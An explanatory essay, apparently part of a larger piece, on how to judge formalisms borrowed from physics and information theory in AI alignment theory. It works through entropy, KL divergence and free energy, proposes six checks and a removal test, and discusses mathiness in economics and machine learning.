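# Entropy, free energy and requisite variety in AI alignment theory: how to judge a borrowed formalism

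## The borrowed quantities and the mathematics they share

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their developers and users intend. Alignment theory works on this problem through argument and mathematics, and much of its subject can't be studied by experiment. Some of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, and the rest concerns existing systems whose goals, if they have any, nobody can simply read from the billions of numbers inside them. Theorists therefore want results that hold whatever the details of a machine, and some older sciences have such results. Thermodynamics limits how much work any engine can get out of heat, and information theory limits how much information any code can carry over a noisy line. A borrowed formalism consists of definitions, equations or theorems taken from one subject and applied to another.

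Lorell (2024), in *Generalized Stat Mech*, describes a common intuition that the tools of statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat through the statistics of many particles, should reveal a good deal about agency and intelligence, but calls the attempts to use them outside physics "pretty shallow and unsatisfying". The essay *Introduction to abstract entropy*, which grew out of its author's research on optimisation, goes back to the basic concepts. Whether a borrowing is shallow depends on how much of the original subject was carried over with the symbols, and a reader can judge that only by knowing what the symbols originally meant.

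### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the theory of information in 1948. Its basic quantity is the information gained on learning that an event of probability p has happened, which is −log p. The mathematical physicist Baez (2024) explains the logarithm by the need for information to add up when probabilities multiply: one particular result of three fair coin tosses has probability 1/8 and carries 3 bits, one for each toss. Shannon entropy is the average of this quantity over a probability distribution:

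H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has a lower entropy, 3/4 × 0.415 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.811 bits, because its tosses are easier to guess. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

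Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so a thing has an entropy only relative to a distribution assigned to it. In one of Baez's puzzles, a trick coin always lands heads. Someone who knows the trick learns nothing from five tosses, while someone who thinks the coin is fair receives 5 bits from the same tosses. Some sources of messages have no exact distribution. In his memoir *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Pierce (1973), an engineer who knew Shannon at Bell Laboratories, concedes that English text has no precise probabilities but defends Shannon's statistical model of it as a good working description.

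KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy) compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits per outcome that a sender wastes by using a code designed for q when the outcomes follow p. For example, recording each toss of the biased coin with one bit, the best possible rate for a fair coin, wastes 0.189 bits per toss, because a better code would need only 0.811 over a long run. Using a code designed for the biased coin to record a fair one wastes 0.208 bits per toss. The divergence therefore depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen under p.

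The divergence is never negative, because ln a ≤ a − 1 for any positive number a. Setting a = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p gives −D(p‖q) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0, with equality only when the two distributions agree everywhere.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains after learning Y. Suppose someone puts the biased coin in a bag with a second coin that lands heads only one time in four, draws one without looking and tosses it. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing which coin was drawn reduces that to 0.811 bits, so the mutual information between coin and toss is 0.189 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the result of the toss reduces the uncertainty about which coin was drawn by the same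 0.189 bits.

Anyone can compute these numbers for any table of probabilities, but Pierce says they matter because of a theorem that relates them. Errors are unavoidable if a source produces information faster than the capacity of the channel. When the source is slower than that, a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired, though this requires complicated encoding and long delays. Engineers can test both parts of the theorem on a real telephone line.

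Some measures in this family don't use probabilities. In 1928, Ralph Hartley proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of available symbols. Pierce considers this idea modern in spirit but of little help with the hard problems of the day. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby defined variety as the number of distinguishable states of a system, or the logarithm of that number. The logarithm equals the Shannon entropy the system would have if all those states were equally likely. Variety is the quantity in Ashby's law of requisite variety, which limits what a controller can achieve.

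### What physics adds to the formula

Thermodynamic entropy is older than Shannon's and was first defined without probabilities. When a system in thermal equilibrium at temperature T gains a small amount of energy dE as heat, its entropy rises by dS = dE/T, in joules per kelvin. Josiah Willard Gibbs later gave entropy a statistical form, −k Σ p ln p, where p is a distribution over the microscopic states of a physical system and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. Baez remarks that Shannon's entropy is a special case of Gibbs's without the constant. Apart from that constant, the two therefore have the same mathematical form, and they differ in how the formula is interpreted and used.

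Experimenters can measure changes in the entropy of hydrogen. If they assume that its entropy is zero at absolute zero, the measurements give 130.68 joules per kelvin per mole at standard temperature and pressure. Baez converts this into about 23 bits of missing information per molecule, and builds a short book around deriving the figure from first principles. Unlike the number of bits in the coin puzzle, which changed with the onlooker's beliefs, this figure is a laboratory result, so a theory of the gas can be tested against it.

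Such a measurement is possible because physics fixes things that Shannon's formula leaves open. Shannon's formula accepts any list of alternatives, whereas in physics the possibilities are the positions and momenta of particles, and Planck's constant sets the unit of volume for counting them. Energy is conserved, so an experimenter can match any energy the gas gains to a loss somewhere else. Temperature can be measured with a thermometer, and bodies in contact come to share it. *Maximizing free energy gain* (Kolchinsky, Marvian and colleagues, 2017) extends the scheme to other conserved quantities that a system can exchange with its surroundings. Volume is paired with pressure, electric charge with voltage, and the number of molecules with chemical potential. Anyone who applies the scheme to a company or a neural network has to find a replacement for each of these, and a way to measure it.

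The formula for entropy does not by itself imply that entropy grows. In *Gibbs variational principles and Boltzmann irreversible theorem*, de Oliveira and Salinas (2026) show that Gibbs's entropy stays constant under the Liouville equation, which describes the exact mechanical motion of an isolated system. To obtain an increase, they add an assumption about the dynamics: the system makes random transitions between states of equal energy, each as likely as its reverse. The entropy of an isolated system then rises until it reaches its maximum. Computing the entropy of a set of opinions therefore gives no reason to expect it to rise without a further assumption about how the opinions change.

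Free energy combines the two accounts, of energy and of entropy:

F = U − TS

Here U is the average energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. At a fixed temperature, F tracks how much of the energy is available for work. *Entropy and spontaneity in an introductory physics course for life science students* (2013) illustrates this with a gas in one half of an insulated box. When the partition is removed, the gas spreads through the whole box. Its energy stays the same, but its entropy rises and its free energy falls. For one mole of an ideal gas that doubles its volume at 300 kelvin, the entropy rises by 5.76 joules per kelvin and the free energy falls by about 1,730 joules. The gas could have done that much work by slowly pushing a piston at the same temperature, but after the free expansion it no longer can.

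### The free energy identity

Gibbs showed that a system at a fixed temperature has its lowest free energy when its states follow one particular distribution. This result comes from an exact identity that depends only on the definitions above.

Take a finite list of states x with energies E(x), and measure temperature in units of energy so that Boltzmann's constant drops out. The Boltzmann distribution gives each state the probability

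b(x) = e^(−E(x)/T) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of e^(−E(x)/T) over all states and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the energy of each state in terms of its probability:

E(x) = −T ln b(x) − T ln Z

Now let q be any distribution at all over the same states. Its free energy is its average energy minus T times its entropy, which is Σ q(x) E(x) + T Σ q(x) ln q(x). Substituting the expression for E(x) turns this into

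F(q) = −T ln Z + T Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/b(x)) = −T ln Z + T D(q‖b)

The term −T ln Z does not depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = b. So −T ln Z is the minimum free energy, and only the Boltzmann distribution b attains it. Any other distribution has a free energy higher than this minimum by T times its divergence from b.

A system with two states, with energies 0 and 1 at T = 1, illustrates the relation. Z is 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.368, the Boltzmann probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and the minimum free energy is −ln 1.368 = −0.313 nats. The uniform distribution has an average energy of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.693, so its free energy is −0.193. This is 0.120 above the minimum, which matches a separate calculation of the uniform distribution's divergence from the Boltzmann distribution. The last two rows below put all the probability on one state.

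| Probabilities of the states with energy 0 and 1 | Average energy | Entropy (nats) | Free energy | Divergence from Boltzmann (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.582 | −0.313 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.193 | 0.120 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.313 |

In every row the free energy is −0.313 plus the divergence. Putting all the probability on the low-energy state gives the lowest energy, but its free energy is higher than the Boltzmann distribution's because it has no entropy. Temperature sets how heavily entropy counts relative to energy. At T = 0.5 the minimum moves to probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119, closer to certainty of the low-energy state.

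The identity is useful when Z cannot be computed. A system of 300 parts with two states each has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to sum over, so the divergence from the Boltzmann distribution cannot be computed directly. The free energy of a simple trial distribution, such as one in which all the parts are independent, is often easy to compute. Since the free energy equals T times the divergence plus a constant, lowering it also lowers the divergence, and this doesn't require knowing Z. *Inverse statistical problems* (2017) points out that nothing is gained by searching over all distributions, because the Boltzmann distribution is one of them. The method helps when the search is restricted to a family of distributions that a person or a computer can handle, though the result is then an approximation.

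### The same identity in physics, statistics and machine learning

In a physical system, the gap in the identity is an amount of work. Kolchinsky and colleagues equate T times the divergence with the most work that can be extracted from a system by letting it interact with surroundings at temperature T. In their procedure, an operator suddenly changes the energies of the states so that the present distribution becomes the Boltzmann distribution for the new energies, then slowly returns the energies to their old values while the system stays in contact with the surroundings. If the two states of the example differ in energy by kT at 300 kelvin, the uniform distribution can yield about 5 × 10⁻²² joules of work. According to *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025), an operator who sets the energies for the wrong probabilities loses work equal to the temperature times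 the divergence between the real probabilities and the assumed ones.

Statisticians reach the same equation without any heat. In Bayesian inference, an investigator starts with prior probabilities for several hypotheses and revises them into posterior probabilities when data arrive. Set T = 1 and let the "energy" of a hypothesis be the negative logarithm of its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. The partition function then becomes the overall probability of the data, the Boltzmann distribution becomes the posterior, and the identity reads

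F(q) = −ln p(data) + D(q‖posterior)

Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and one makes the data 2.718 times as probable as the other does. The posterior probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. If an investigator ignores the data and stays at even odds, the free energy is 0.120 nats above the minimum. These numbers match those of the two-state system because the two energies again differ by 1, although this problem involves no physical temperature.

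The overlap is well known to people who work across these fields. *Ab initio Canonical Sampling based on Variational Inference* (2022) derives a physicists' bound on free energy from the KL divergence, as statisticians do. In the other direction, *Inference with minimal Gibbs free energy in information field theory* (2010) recovers signals from data by minimising a free energy at T = 1, which amounts to minimising the divergence between an approximate posterior and the exact one. In machine learning, *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) uses the identity to measure how good an approximation is. Two further borrowings start from the Bayesian version: the free energy principle, a theory of brains and living things, and Watanabe's free energy formula, which concerns the term −ln p(data) for models such as neural networks.

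The identity turns up in all these places because it is a fact about probability distributions. The derivation didn't require E to be energy, and it would work equally well if E were the price of a house. A suitable E also always exists. For any distribution p that gives every state a nonzero probability, and any positive T, defining E(x) as −T ln p(x) makes p the Boltzmann distribution for that "energy" and the minimiser of the corresponding free energy. The sudden step in the extraction procedure sets the energies to these same values, but there an experimenter has to change real energies in an apparatus and can measure the work, whereas defining E on paper involves no physical work. Showing that an AI system minimises a free energy written down for it therefore does not show that the system obeys thermodynamics.

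One objection to drawing the line here comes from within physics. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed treating statistical mechanics as a form of inference. If we choose the distribution with the largest entropy that fits what we know, the usual rules of calculation follow immediately. In Jaynes's view, these rules give the best available estimates, whether or not an experiment later agrees with them. If that is right, the rules were never specific to heat, and people in other subjects may use them too. But Jaynes also kept the statistical part of the theory sharply separate from the physical part, which is the correct enumeration of a system's states and their properties. Anyone who borrows the inference still has to supply that enumeration for their own subject.

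De Oliveira and Salinas describe a model of a magnet in which atoms on a cubic lattice point up or down. Nearest neighbours tend to align, while second neighbours along one axis tend to oppose each other. Physicists map the model's phases by minimising the free energy of simple trial distributions, first with independent atoms and then with some interacting pairs. The second map shows an inflection in the boundary of the disordered phase where that phase meets two ordered phases, as do experiments on manganese phosphide. The inequality behind the method also holds for energies that no magnet has, so the agreement with experiment came from the particular interactions that the physicists put into the model.

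## The checks in order and why readers skip them

Claude Shannon expected people who borrowed information theory to test it in their own subjects, as physicists tested their model of the magnet against experiments. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked in its newsletter whether members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with an editorial called "The Bandwagon". According to *TMI*, a biographical chapter on Shannon, the 573-word editorial was a rare intervention from someone who normally avoided conflict.

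Shannon expected many concepts from information theory to prove useful in other fields, and he thought some early results were promising. But the core of the theory is a branch of mathematics. Its theorems follow from premises, so anyone applying them to a new field has to check whether the premises hold there. Shannon wrote that establishing an application is "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". It requires the slow work of forming hypotheses and testing them by experiment.

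In *Two Famous Papers* (1958), the information theorist Elias mocked an engineer who notices that psychology and information theory have similar vocabularies, announces that psychology now has a sound scientific basis, and leaves the details to the psychologists. Elias recommended instead spending several years working with a competent psychologist. Pierce complained in a 1961 book, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Information Theory and Psychology* (2016), that much of the work in psychology only attached new terms to old and vague ideas, in the apparent hope that "sympathetic magic" would make them clear.

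Some psychologists did run the experiments, and early results suggested that average reaction time rises in a straight line with the uncertainty of the signal, measured in bits. Donald Laming published a theory of reaction times based on information theory in 1968, but later concluded from further results that the idea did not work. Psychologists still learned something from the failed borrowing, because Laming's theory was definite enough for an experiment to contradict.

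### Six checks

Suppose a consultant writes that the entropy of a growing company always rises, so managers must keep putting in energy to hold the staff to the founders' goals. A reader can check this use of entropy in six steps. The order matters because the later steps rely on the earlier ones. For example, nobody can measure a quantity without knowing what it is.

1. Say what each symbol stands for. Every symbol needs a counterpart in the new subject and, if it is a quantity, a unit. The consultant's entropy could be the Shannon entropy, in bits, of the answers employees give when someone asks them for the company's main goal. Energy could be the hours that managers spend explaining that goal. The borrowing fails here if a symbol has no counterpart, or if its meaning changes partway through the argument.

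2. Read what the theorem proves and whether its premises hold. The proof by de Oliveira and Salinas that entropy rises assumes that each random move is as likely as its reverse. Employees who copy their manager are more likely to adopt the manager's answer than to drop it, so the entropy of their answers can fall. The signs of failure are a premise that the new subject doesn't satisfy and a theorem that answers some other question. Elias's satire includes an author who meets a difficult nonlinear problem in radar and solves an unrelated linear one instead.

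3. Fix what is counted and with what weights. If half the employees answer "profit" and half answer "safety", the entropy is 1 bit. If the survey then splits "safety" into the safety of customers and the safety of the public, and the two are equally popular, the entropy becomes 1.5 bits, although nobody has changed their mind. A similar choice arises with the base measure, the weights given to possibilities before anyone observes or selects anything. Entropies of continuous quantities depend on it, and so do claims about what "most possibilities" are like. A conclusion is in trouble if it changes under another list or weighting that is just as reasonable.

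4. Name an observation that would contradict the claim. A formalism has testable content if it has a consequence, not already assumed in it, that an observation could contradict. The consultant's claim seems to rule out a company that triples its staff while their answers converge and the managers do nothing. But if the consultant responds to every such company by saying that somebody must have put in energy unseen, the claim fits whatever happens.

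5. Measure the variables independently of the claim. A survey can measure the entropy of the answers before anyone knows how the company will fare. The check fails if the only evidence of high entropy is the trouble that entropy is supposed to explain.

6. Derive a prediction and test it. The consultant might predict that companies with higher entropy this year will miss more deadlines next year. A fair test compares this forecast with one from a simpler measure, such as the share of employees who disagree with the founders. The borrowing fails if the prediction turns out false. It also gains no support from a true prediction that doesn't follow from the formalism.

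Authors can often repair a borrowing that fails a check. The consultant could drop the second law and propose, as an ordinary hypothesis, that disagreement grows with size. Different borrowings have problems at different checks. For the Good Regulator Theorem, a result about what a controller must be like, the main question is what the proof establishes. For the free energy principle, it is whether any observation could contradict the theory.

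### The removal test

A quicker test to use alongside these checks is to rewrite the argument without the borrowed words and symbols, keep everything else, and see what is lost. If the argument has as much support as before and predicts the same things, the borrowed terms were decorative. The consultant's claim becomes "as a company grows, its staff will disagree more about its goals unless managers keep explaining them", which loses nothing and is easier to argue with. Shannon's theorem about noisy channels becomes "sending too fast causes errors", and an engineer can no longer use it to calculate the fastest rate that allows reliable communication.

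The idea has a precedent in AI research. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to programmers giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". *Wishful Mnemonics* (2023) reproduces his advice to call the main loop "G0034" instead, and then try to convince someone that G0034 does some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels. If the programmer renames the second label "G1073", the program works as before but no longer appears to represent anything about happiness.

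A borrowed formalism can be useful by yielding a prediction, as the model of the magnet did, or a proof from premises that someone can check, as in the theory of channels. It can also expose an ambiguity that prose had hidden. The paper that introduced batch normalization, a technique for training neural networks, attributes the technique's success to a reduction in how much the distribution of activity inside the network changes. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) points out that the paper doesn't specify which measure of divergence it means. Anyone who writes the explanation as an equation has to choose one, and the choice can affect which of two changes counts as larger.

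A metaphor can be useful without doing any of this, as long as its author labels it as one. Dropout trains a neural network while switching off randomly chosen parts of it. The paper that introduced it contains a long speculation about a resemblance to sexual reproduction, but Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper for keeping the comparison in a section headed "Motivation". The comparison may suggest what to try next, but the case for dropout rests on how well the trained networks perform and would be just as strong if the biology were wrong.

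### A thermodynamic proposal for alignment

One short proposal on an online forum makes a stronger claim. Its author, who writes as a philosopher and linguist, wants to ground alignment in thermodynamics literally, and denies that this is a metaphor. The proposal treats societies and AI systems as structures that minimise entropy, which the author equates with disorder, suffering and waste. An AI system would maximise

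J = (complexity rate × efficiency × coherence) / entropic waste

under several constraints. If an action pushes any individual's internal entropy above a critical limit, J becomes minus infinity. Any strategy that ends another agent's conscious existence is undefined. Deception uses energy in proportion to the time it lasts, so the author concludes that it must eventually exceed any available supply.

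Without the physics, the proposal is roughly that an AI system should increase complexity, efficiency and coherence with little waste, must not make anyone suffer beyond a certain limit, and must not kill. It also includes the claim that lies fail in the long run because they take a lot of effort to keep up. Removing the physics from the first part loses no calculation, because the terms of J have no units and no procedure for measuring them. Physical entropy is also a poor stand-in for suffering, because heating a cup of water raises its entropy without making anyone suffer.

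In plain words, the prohibitions look like moral choices, although the author denies this and compares them to the rule against dividing by zero. The author chose to set J to minus infinity when an individual suffers too much, and somebody else could write an equally consistent formula without that term. No law of thermodynamics prevents a machine from killing a person. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an individual and how much suffering is too much, even though the author says that nobody would need to specify human values under this scheme.

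The argument about deception does borrow a physical quantity, but the physics doesn't support the argument. If the total energy used grows in proportion to time, the power is constant. A 10-watt lamp uses 0.24 kilowatt-hours a day, so its total consumption eventually passes any fixed amount, but it stays lit for as long as someone supplies the 10 watts. Keeping accurate records also takes energy, so by the same reasoning honesty would become unsustainable too.

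Two parts of the argument survive the rewriting. The author argues that unpredictable inspections can deter bad behaviour. This is true if the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeds the gain, but it is ordinary reasoning about incentives. The author also offers a test of the link between entropy and suffering: errors in the brain's predictions should correlate with stress markers such as the hormone cortisol, and if they don't, the framework fails. The author deserves credit for naming a result that would refute the proposal, but the hypothesis is about the brain, so a positive result would not show that cruelty is physically unsustainable.

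### Why readers skip the checks

A reader could do most of these checks with a pencil in half an hour. People often skip them partly because notation is persuasive even when it means nothing. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested this on 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, recruited through an online labour market. Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could refer to.

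On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one. The effect depended on what they had studied:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

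Only the last two differences are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the medical group is too small to support a conclusion. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training find it hard to evaluate an equation, but points out that the experiment didn't test this explanation and that the groups may differ in other ways. The participants also had little reason to look closely, since they earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work.

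Mathematical training may protect readers against a meaningless equation, but it is less clear that it protects them when the equations are correct and the problem is in the words around them. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, the economist Romer (2015) accused some of the best-known theorists in a highly mathematical field of "mathiness", which means mixing words and symbols without tight links between them, so that a claim can slip from one meaning to another.

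One of Romer's examples is a 2010 paper in which Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott add an input called "location" to the production of goods. Romer objects that location has no unit and refers to nothing anyone could observe. McGrattan and Prescott assume a country's supply of location is proportional to its population, and Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a 5-year-old child.

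The economics blogger Noah Smith replied in Noahpinion's *Paul Romer on Mathiness* (2015) that human capital, which Romer holds up as a model of good theory, is hardly better. Nobody can buy or sell a person's skills separately from the person, so their value is hard to measure cleanly. Romer, in *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker*, answered that an imperfect map is better than scribbling, and offered to bet $10,000 that "location" would never lead to a revision of official US statistics. Smith is right that measurement comes in degrees, but economists can estimate human capital from schooling and wages, and then argue about the estimates. If location is always proportional to population, a reader can replace "location" with "population" in the equations and change only the wording.

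*In After Mathiness of Discontent* (Andolfatto, 2015) defended another of Romer's targets, a 2009 paper by Robert Lucas. Lucas had written that we know adding knowledge embodied in books and machines to a growth model "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer called this false because in some models it does. Andolfatto considered the complaint a matter of English rather than mathematics, and thought Romer should have criticised the model's logic or its fit to data. Romer replied in *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters* that the sentence diverted attention from a flaw in the model's logic. In Lucas's model, people learn only by meeting someone more productive, and a person's productivity has no upper limit. If the most productive people could write books, output would jump by an absurd factor. A reader who checked only the equations would have missed this, because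 the model left books out.

Romer also has evidence that few people check even the equations. A proof in Lucas's paper requires α/γ to be less than 1, where α and γ are two positive quantities in the model. The same page contains the equation γ = αγ/(γ + δ), with δ also positive. Dividing both sides by γ gives α = γ + δ, so α/γ is greater than 1. Romer calls this an honest slip that anyone could make, but colleagues, reviewers and editors had all missed it. He fears that readers who waste too much effort on checking will stop taking any mathematics seriously, and that authors would then have no reason to do the hard work of good theory.

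Lipton and Steinhardt applied Romer's term to machine learning. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a draft needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of technical depth. Some papers include theorems that don't support their main claims. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks, contains a proof that the method converges on convex problems, which have a single valley to descend into. Training neural networks is a non-convex problem, and other researchers later found the proof to be wrong. The support for Adam came from its good performance in experiments, not from the theorem. Closer to alignment, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains an equation relating intelligence to "optimization power". Lipton and Steinhardt object to its assumption that a single number can measure each of these.

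Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples to illustrate a complaint, including some from their own papers. They can only speculate that the problem is growing. They grant that high standards can delay original ideas, and would rather see an idea published in a paper that ignores their advice than not published at all. They suggest that authors who are unsure about a theorem or an explanation ask whether they would rely on it to make a prediction or to get a system working.

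Later studies have counted equations in large numbers of papers. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that papers with more equations tend to get higher contribution scores from reviewers, but hardly differ in their novelty scores. This fits the advice that Lipton received, but it would also fit if papers with more mathematics really do contribute more. There is some evidence that equations help. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), machine learning papers with up to five equations per page took less time to reproduce than papers with none. Another researcher can learn exactly what to build from an equation, and readers who responded to mathiness by ignoring all notation would lose that information.

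## Check what each symbol stands for, with two cases from economics

Scholars have already done much of the first check for two borrowings in economics. Nineteenth-century economists modelled the satisfaction people get from goods on energy in physics, and economists in this century have used Shannon's mutual information to measure attention.

### Utility as energy

Economists call that satisfaction utility, and the extra satisfaction from one more unit of a good its marginal utility. From the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras, Vilfredo Pareto and others built a theory of prices on these ideas, which grew into neoclassical economics. Irving Fisher remarked in a doctoral dissertation of 1892, *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, that hardly any writer on economics failed to compare the subject with mechanics. Fisher had studied under Gibbs and, according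 to Smith and Foley (2008), tried to bring the comparison up to date with thermodynamics. Fisher set out the correspondences in a table:

| Mechanics | Economics |
|---|---|
| Particle | Individual |
| Space | Commodity |
| Force | Marginal utility or disutility |
| Work | Disutility |
| Energy | Utility |

Disutility is the burden of producing goods or paying for them. Some relations between the mechanical quantities also hold between their economic counterparts. Force times distance gives energy, just as marginal utility times quantity gives utility. A particle rests where the forces on it balance, just as a person stops buying bread when the marginal utility of another loaf equals the disutility of paying for it.

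All of this concerns things at rest. For a moving particle, mechanics also uses mass, velocity and time. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the work a force does on a particle equals the particle's gain in kinetic energy, ½mv². If the force comes from a potential energy V, that work also equals the particle's loss of V, so ½mv² + V stays constant. For example, a one-kilogram stone dropped from five metres loses 49 joules of potential energy and gains 49 joules of kinetic energy, so it lands at about 10 metres per second.

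Fisher's table has no row for mass, velocity or kinetic energy. The nearest candidate is the money a person has or spends. But Hands (1992) explains in *More Light and Less Heat* that the conservation law would then require utility and income to add up to a constant, although they have different units. Converting utility into money doesn't help, because trade can raise the total. Someone who would have paid $5 for a sandwich and gets it for $3 is $2 better off, and the seller has probably gained too. Gains like these are the reason people trade.

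### Whether total utility exists

Energy has another property that utility may lack. Lifting a stone onto a shelf takes the same work against gravity by any route. If utility had this property, the satisfaction from a basket of goods could not depend on the order in which a person acquired them.

Suppose that when someone has x loaves of bread and y bottles of wine, the marginal utility of bread is 2y and that of wine is x. Starting from nothing, the person acquires one loaf and one bottle, a little at a time. If the bread comes first, it adds nothing because there is no wine yet, and the wine then adds 1. If the wine comes first, it adds nothing, and the bread then adds 2. The total depends on the order, so one loaf and one bottle together have no definite utility.

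An economist can still find a utility function in this case, because the terms on which people are willing to trade reveal only the ratio of their marginal utilities. Multiplying both marginal utilities by x leaves the ratio unchanged and gives 2xy and x², which are the slopes of the function x²y. This function gives one loaf and one bottle a utility of 1 by either route. With two goods, such a multiplier exists under mild conditions, but with three it may not. Suppose a person's marginal utility of bread equals the amount of wine they have, that of wine equals the amount of cheese, and that of cheese equals the amount of bread. Then no multiplier works, and this person could accept a series of small swaps, each exactly fair by their own valuation at the time, and end up with less of everything.

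This is the integrability problem. The mathematician Hermann Laurent raised it in letters to the economists around 1900. In 1906 the mathematician Vito Volterra, reviewing a book by Pareto, pointed out that it arises only when there are three or more goods. Pareto responded by analysing how satisfaction depends on the order in which people consume things, but the problem is whether their choices fit any utility function.

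Fisher had already stated the condition in 1892. He accepted that total utility would not exist if the condition failed, but he did not think this damaged the theory of prices. If we picture marginal utilities as an arrow at each point, prices depend on the arrow's direction and not on its length. Physicists can't choose the length of a force's arrow freely, because they can measure the force in newtons.

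### Mirowski's charge and the replies

The historian of economics Philip Mirowski used these problems to attack the whole school in his 1989 book *More Heat Than Light*. According to the summary in Shells and Pebbles' *The History of Mathematics in Economics I* (2015), he argued that Walras, Jevons and Fisher borrowed models based on the conservation of energy without understanding them well or acknowledging that they were often unsuitable. Mirowski called the result "brazen daylight robbery". He thought economists who took the analogy strictly would have to accept a conservation law that makes no sense and tastes that consumption can never change, while those who gave it up would have no theory of value left.

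Some critics disputed Mirowski's history. Mouchot (1998), in *A Comment on Philip Mirowski's Analysis of Utility Theory*, notes that most of the founders did mention an analogy with physics, but that Mirowski goes beyond what they said when he claims their model was purely a transposition of it. In *Non-natural Social Science* (1993), a volume of responses to Mirowski's book, Jack Birner turns Mirowski's accusation of a hidden agenda against Mirowski's own philosophy of mathematics. Others thought the model's origin in physics no longer mattered. Smith and Foley write that economists gradually abandoned the parallel, along with the idea of utility as a measurable counterpart to energy.

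Hands accepts most of the history but rejects the verdict. Energy was one of several influences, and casual observation was another. Economists assume that prices rise when demand exceeds supply because in most markets they do. Hands also quotes a reply by McCloskey, who said the core of economics is the idea that self-interest, limited by competition, produces important social forces. Economists have used that idea since the eighteenth century, before there was a physics of energy to copy.

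The most substantial reply is that demand theory rests on choice under a budget and has testable consequences, wherever its mathematics came from. Let e be the least money with which a household can reach a given level of satisfaction at given prices. If the price of coffee rises very slightly, e rises by the increase times the quantity of coffee the household buys. The quantity of each good is therefore the slope of e with respect to that good's price. Since the order of differentiation does not matter, the response of coffee purchases to the price of tea must equal the response of tea purchases to the price of coffee, provided the household receives enough extra income to stay as well off as before. For example, if a rise of one cent per gram in the price of coffee, with this compensation, makes a household buy 2 grams more tea a week, the same compensated rise in the price of tea must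 make it buy 2 grams more coffee a week.

Economists name this Slutsky symmetry after Eugen Slutsky, who published it in 1915. They don't need to observe satisfaction to test it. With x for quantities, p for prices and M for income, the compensated response is

S_ij = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j ∂x_i/∂M

and every term on the right can come from records of what people bought. Symmetry means that S_ij = S_ji for every pair of goods. With two goods it holds for anyone who spends their whole income and responds only to relative prices. With three or more goods a household's purchases can violate it, which is also where Volterra's difficulty begins.

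Hands shows that the energy analogy requires a stronger condition than Slutsky symmetry. For prices to be the slopes of a utility function, as forces are the slopes of a potential energy, the effect of the quantity of good j on the price of good i must equal the effect of the quantity of good i on the price of good j. This implies, among other things, that all goods have the same income elasticity, so purchases of every good grow by the same percentage when income rises. A household that spends its whole income would then buy twice as much salt if its income doubled. Real households don't, so the analogy taken literally leads to a false prediction.

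In the 1940s Paul Samuelson hoped to show that whenever prices settle at an equilibrium, one can also predict which way the equilibrium moves when conditions change. Hands points out that the stronger symmetry would guarantee this result, but that Slutsky symmetry, the weaker condition economists settled for, does not. Under the stronger symmetry, the market would behave like a ball rolling down a hill. Without it, the theory of individual choice puts almost no restrictions on total demand in a market, and the market may have several equilibria or unstable ones.

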